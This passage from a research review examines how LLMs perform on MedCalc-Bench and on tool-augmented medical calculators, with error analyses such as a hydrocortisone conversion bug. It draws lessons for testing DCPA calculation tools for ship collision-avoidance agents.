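*MedCalc-Bench*, a larger test first published in 2024, concluded that no model was then reliable enough for clinical use. The current version has 1,100 patient notes, 20 for each of 55 calculators. Answers from equations must be within 5% of the reference answer, and scores based on counting points must match exactly.

Much of the difficulty comes from remembering the formulas. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) reports that errors in medical knowledge, such as recalling a formula wrongly, made up most of the failures before training. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) tested this by adding the formula or scoring rules to the question, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the benchmark should test whether a model can use a calculator, because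 doctors don't have to recite these formulas from memory.

GLM-4.6V still got 198 questions wrong after some extra guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe then gave these to a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, which solved 140. From this, the paper attributes about 30 percentage points of the original errors to formulas, 5–13 to arithmetic and 3–5 to finding the patient's values. The first figure is well supported, but the other two are guesswork. GPT-5.2-Thinking is better at both reading notes and calculating, so its extra successes can't all be attributed to arithmetic. GLM-4.6V could also run Python, which should already have prevented many arithmetic errors.

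Scores have since reached about 87%. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026, a different team from AgentThink's), GPT-5.5 wrote a Python calculator for each of the 55 formulas. A small fine-tuned model, Qwen3-8B, then extracted the values from each note, and the calculator computed the result.

| System | Correct answers |
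|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B without a calculator | 69.46% |
| The same, with calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory | 73.27% |
| The same, with calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote from looked-up rules, tested and repaired | 86.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing its own code for each question | 86.24% |

The calculators raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Most of that gain depended on GPT-5.5 looking up the rules and fixing its mistakes, because the calculators it wrote from memory added less than four points. The comparison isolates the effect of the calculators fairly well, but it doesn't separate the benefit of exact arithmetic from the benefit of having the formula.

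Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model tested in another study, wrote its own code and did about as well as a small model with prepared calculators. This complicates the earlier finding that purpose-built calculators beat code. The case for a fixed calculator now depends less on accuracy than on being able to test it in advance and run it with a small model.

### Wrong values and wrong calculators

Zhong and colleagues traced the 146 wrong answers from their best system. In 80 of them, the small model had taken at least one wrong value from the note. In one case, a man's notes mentioned atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, but the model didn't infer that he had high cholesterol. His heart risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. Both scores usually count as moderate risk, but the same error would move a patient with a true score of 4 into the low-risk group.

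Small error rates add up, as they do in a DCPA calculation. The model got 97.47% of values right, and a calculator needs six values on average. If errors were independent, about 14% of notes would contain at least one error. Only 7% of the final answers were wrong for this reason, so the errors must cluster in certain notes or often make no difference to the answer.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the other 66 wrong answers to the calculators. One program checked whether a drug's name contained "cortisone" before checking for "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. It converted about 163 milligrams of hydrocortisone to 4.89 milligrams of dexamethasone, 20% less than the usual conversion gives. The program gave no error message and would make the same mistake every time it converted hydrocortisone.

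The count of 66 is slightly doubtful. The calculators got only 56 notes wrong when Zhong and colleagues gave them the correct values for all 1,100, so at least ten of the 66 errors must have another cause. Perhaps the model found the right value but wrote it in a form that the program mishandled.

Each calculator had to pass only eight randomly chosen examples, so a fault that affects one case in ten would go undetected 43% of the time. Other medical tools have similar problems. *AgentMD* describes a collection of over 2,000 calculators that a language model wrote from research abstracts, and a sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests. Even the official calculators that produce MedCalc-Bench's reference answers contained more than 20 errors, according to Krohn-Grimberghe. One calculator's code misspelt "liver disease", so patients with liver disease got no points for it.

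These faults are another reason to give a ship one fixed estimator and to test it on unusual cases, since tests on a few ordinary encounters would miss a fault like the hydrocortisone one.

The errors in reading clinical notes are less relevant to ships. If the estimator takes its inputs directly from sensors, a ship's agent would face this problem only with information that arrives in words, such as a lookout's report or a radio call from another ship.

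### Why clinical calculations are easier to test

| Study | Was the tool's contribution isolated? | Was the test closed-loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Andriuškevičius and Sun (aircraft) | No, every agent had the tools | Yes |
| Xue and colleagues (aircraft) | No, the conflict detector always ran | Yes |
| Sharifi and colleagues (drones) | No tool | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues (driving) | No, training changed as well | No |
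| Govindarajulu Kaliamurthi and Liu (driving) | No, the student never had the figures | No |
| Goodell and colleagues (medicine) | Yes | No |
| Zhong and colleagues (medicine) | Mostly, but formula and arithmetic together | No |

None of these studies isolates a calculation tool in a closed loop. The medical studies come closest, and their task makes the tool much easier to isolate.

A clinical calculation has one right answer once the patient's values and the version of the formula are settled, so a program can mark an agent's answer. In an encounter between ships, however, several manoeuvres are often acceptable, and experienced examiners may disagree about which is best.

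A clinical question also stays the same while the model works on it. The system with prepared calculators took about 2.6 seconds per note, but its answers would have been just as correct if it had taken a minute. On a ship, the DCPA and the room to turn can change while the model works.

In a clinical test, each patient's note is a separate question, so a wrong answer doesn't affect the next one. The test therefore doesn't need a simulator or other vessels that respond, and researchers can run thousands of trials cheaply. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that in air traffic dialogue, a model's early mistakes could lead to more.

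Test answers can be marked incorrectly. Of the 58 questions that GPT-5.2-Thinking failed in Krohn-Grimberghe's test, 19 had a faulty reference answer or another evaluation problem, and another 10 were ambiguous. A distance at closest point of approach (DCPA) is easier to mark than a clinical score because anyone can recompute it from the positions and velocities.

These tests also check only whether the calculated number is correct. They don't show whether doctors who used the calculators chose better treatments, or whether patients did better. The equivalent for ships would be a test of whether an agent reports the right DCPA, but not of which way it then turns.
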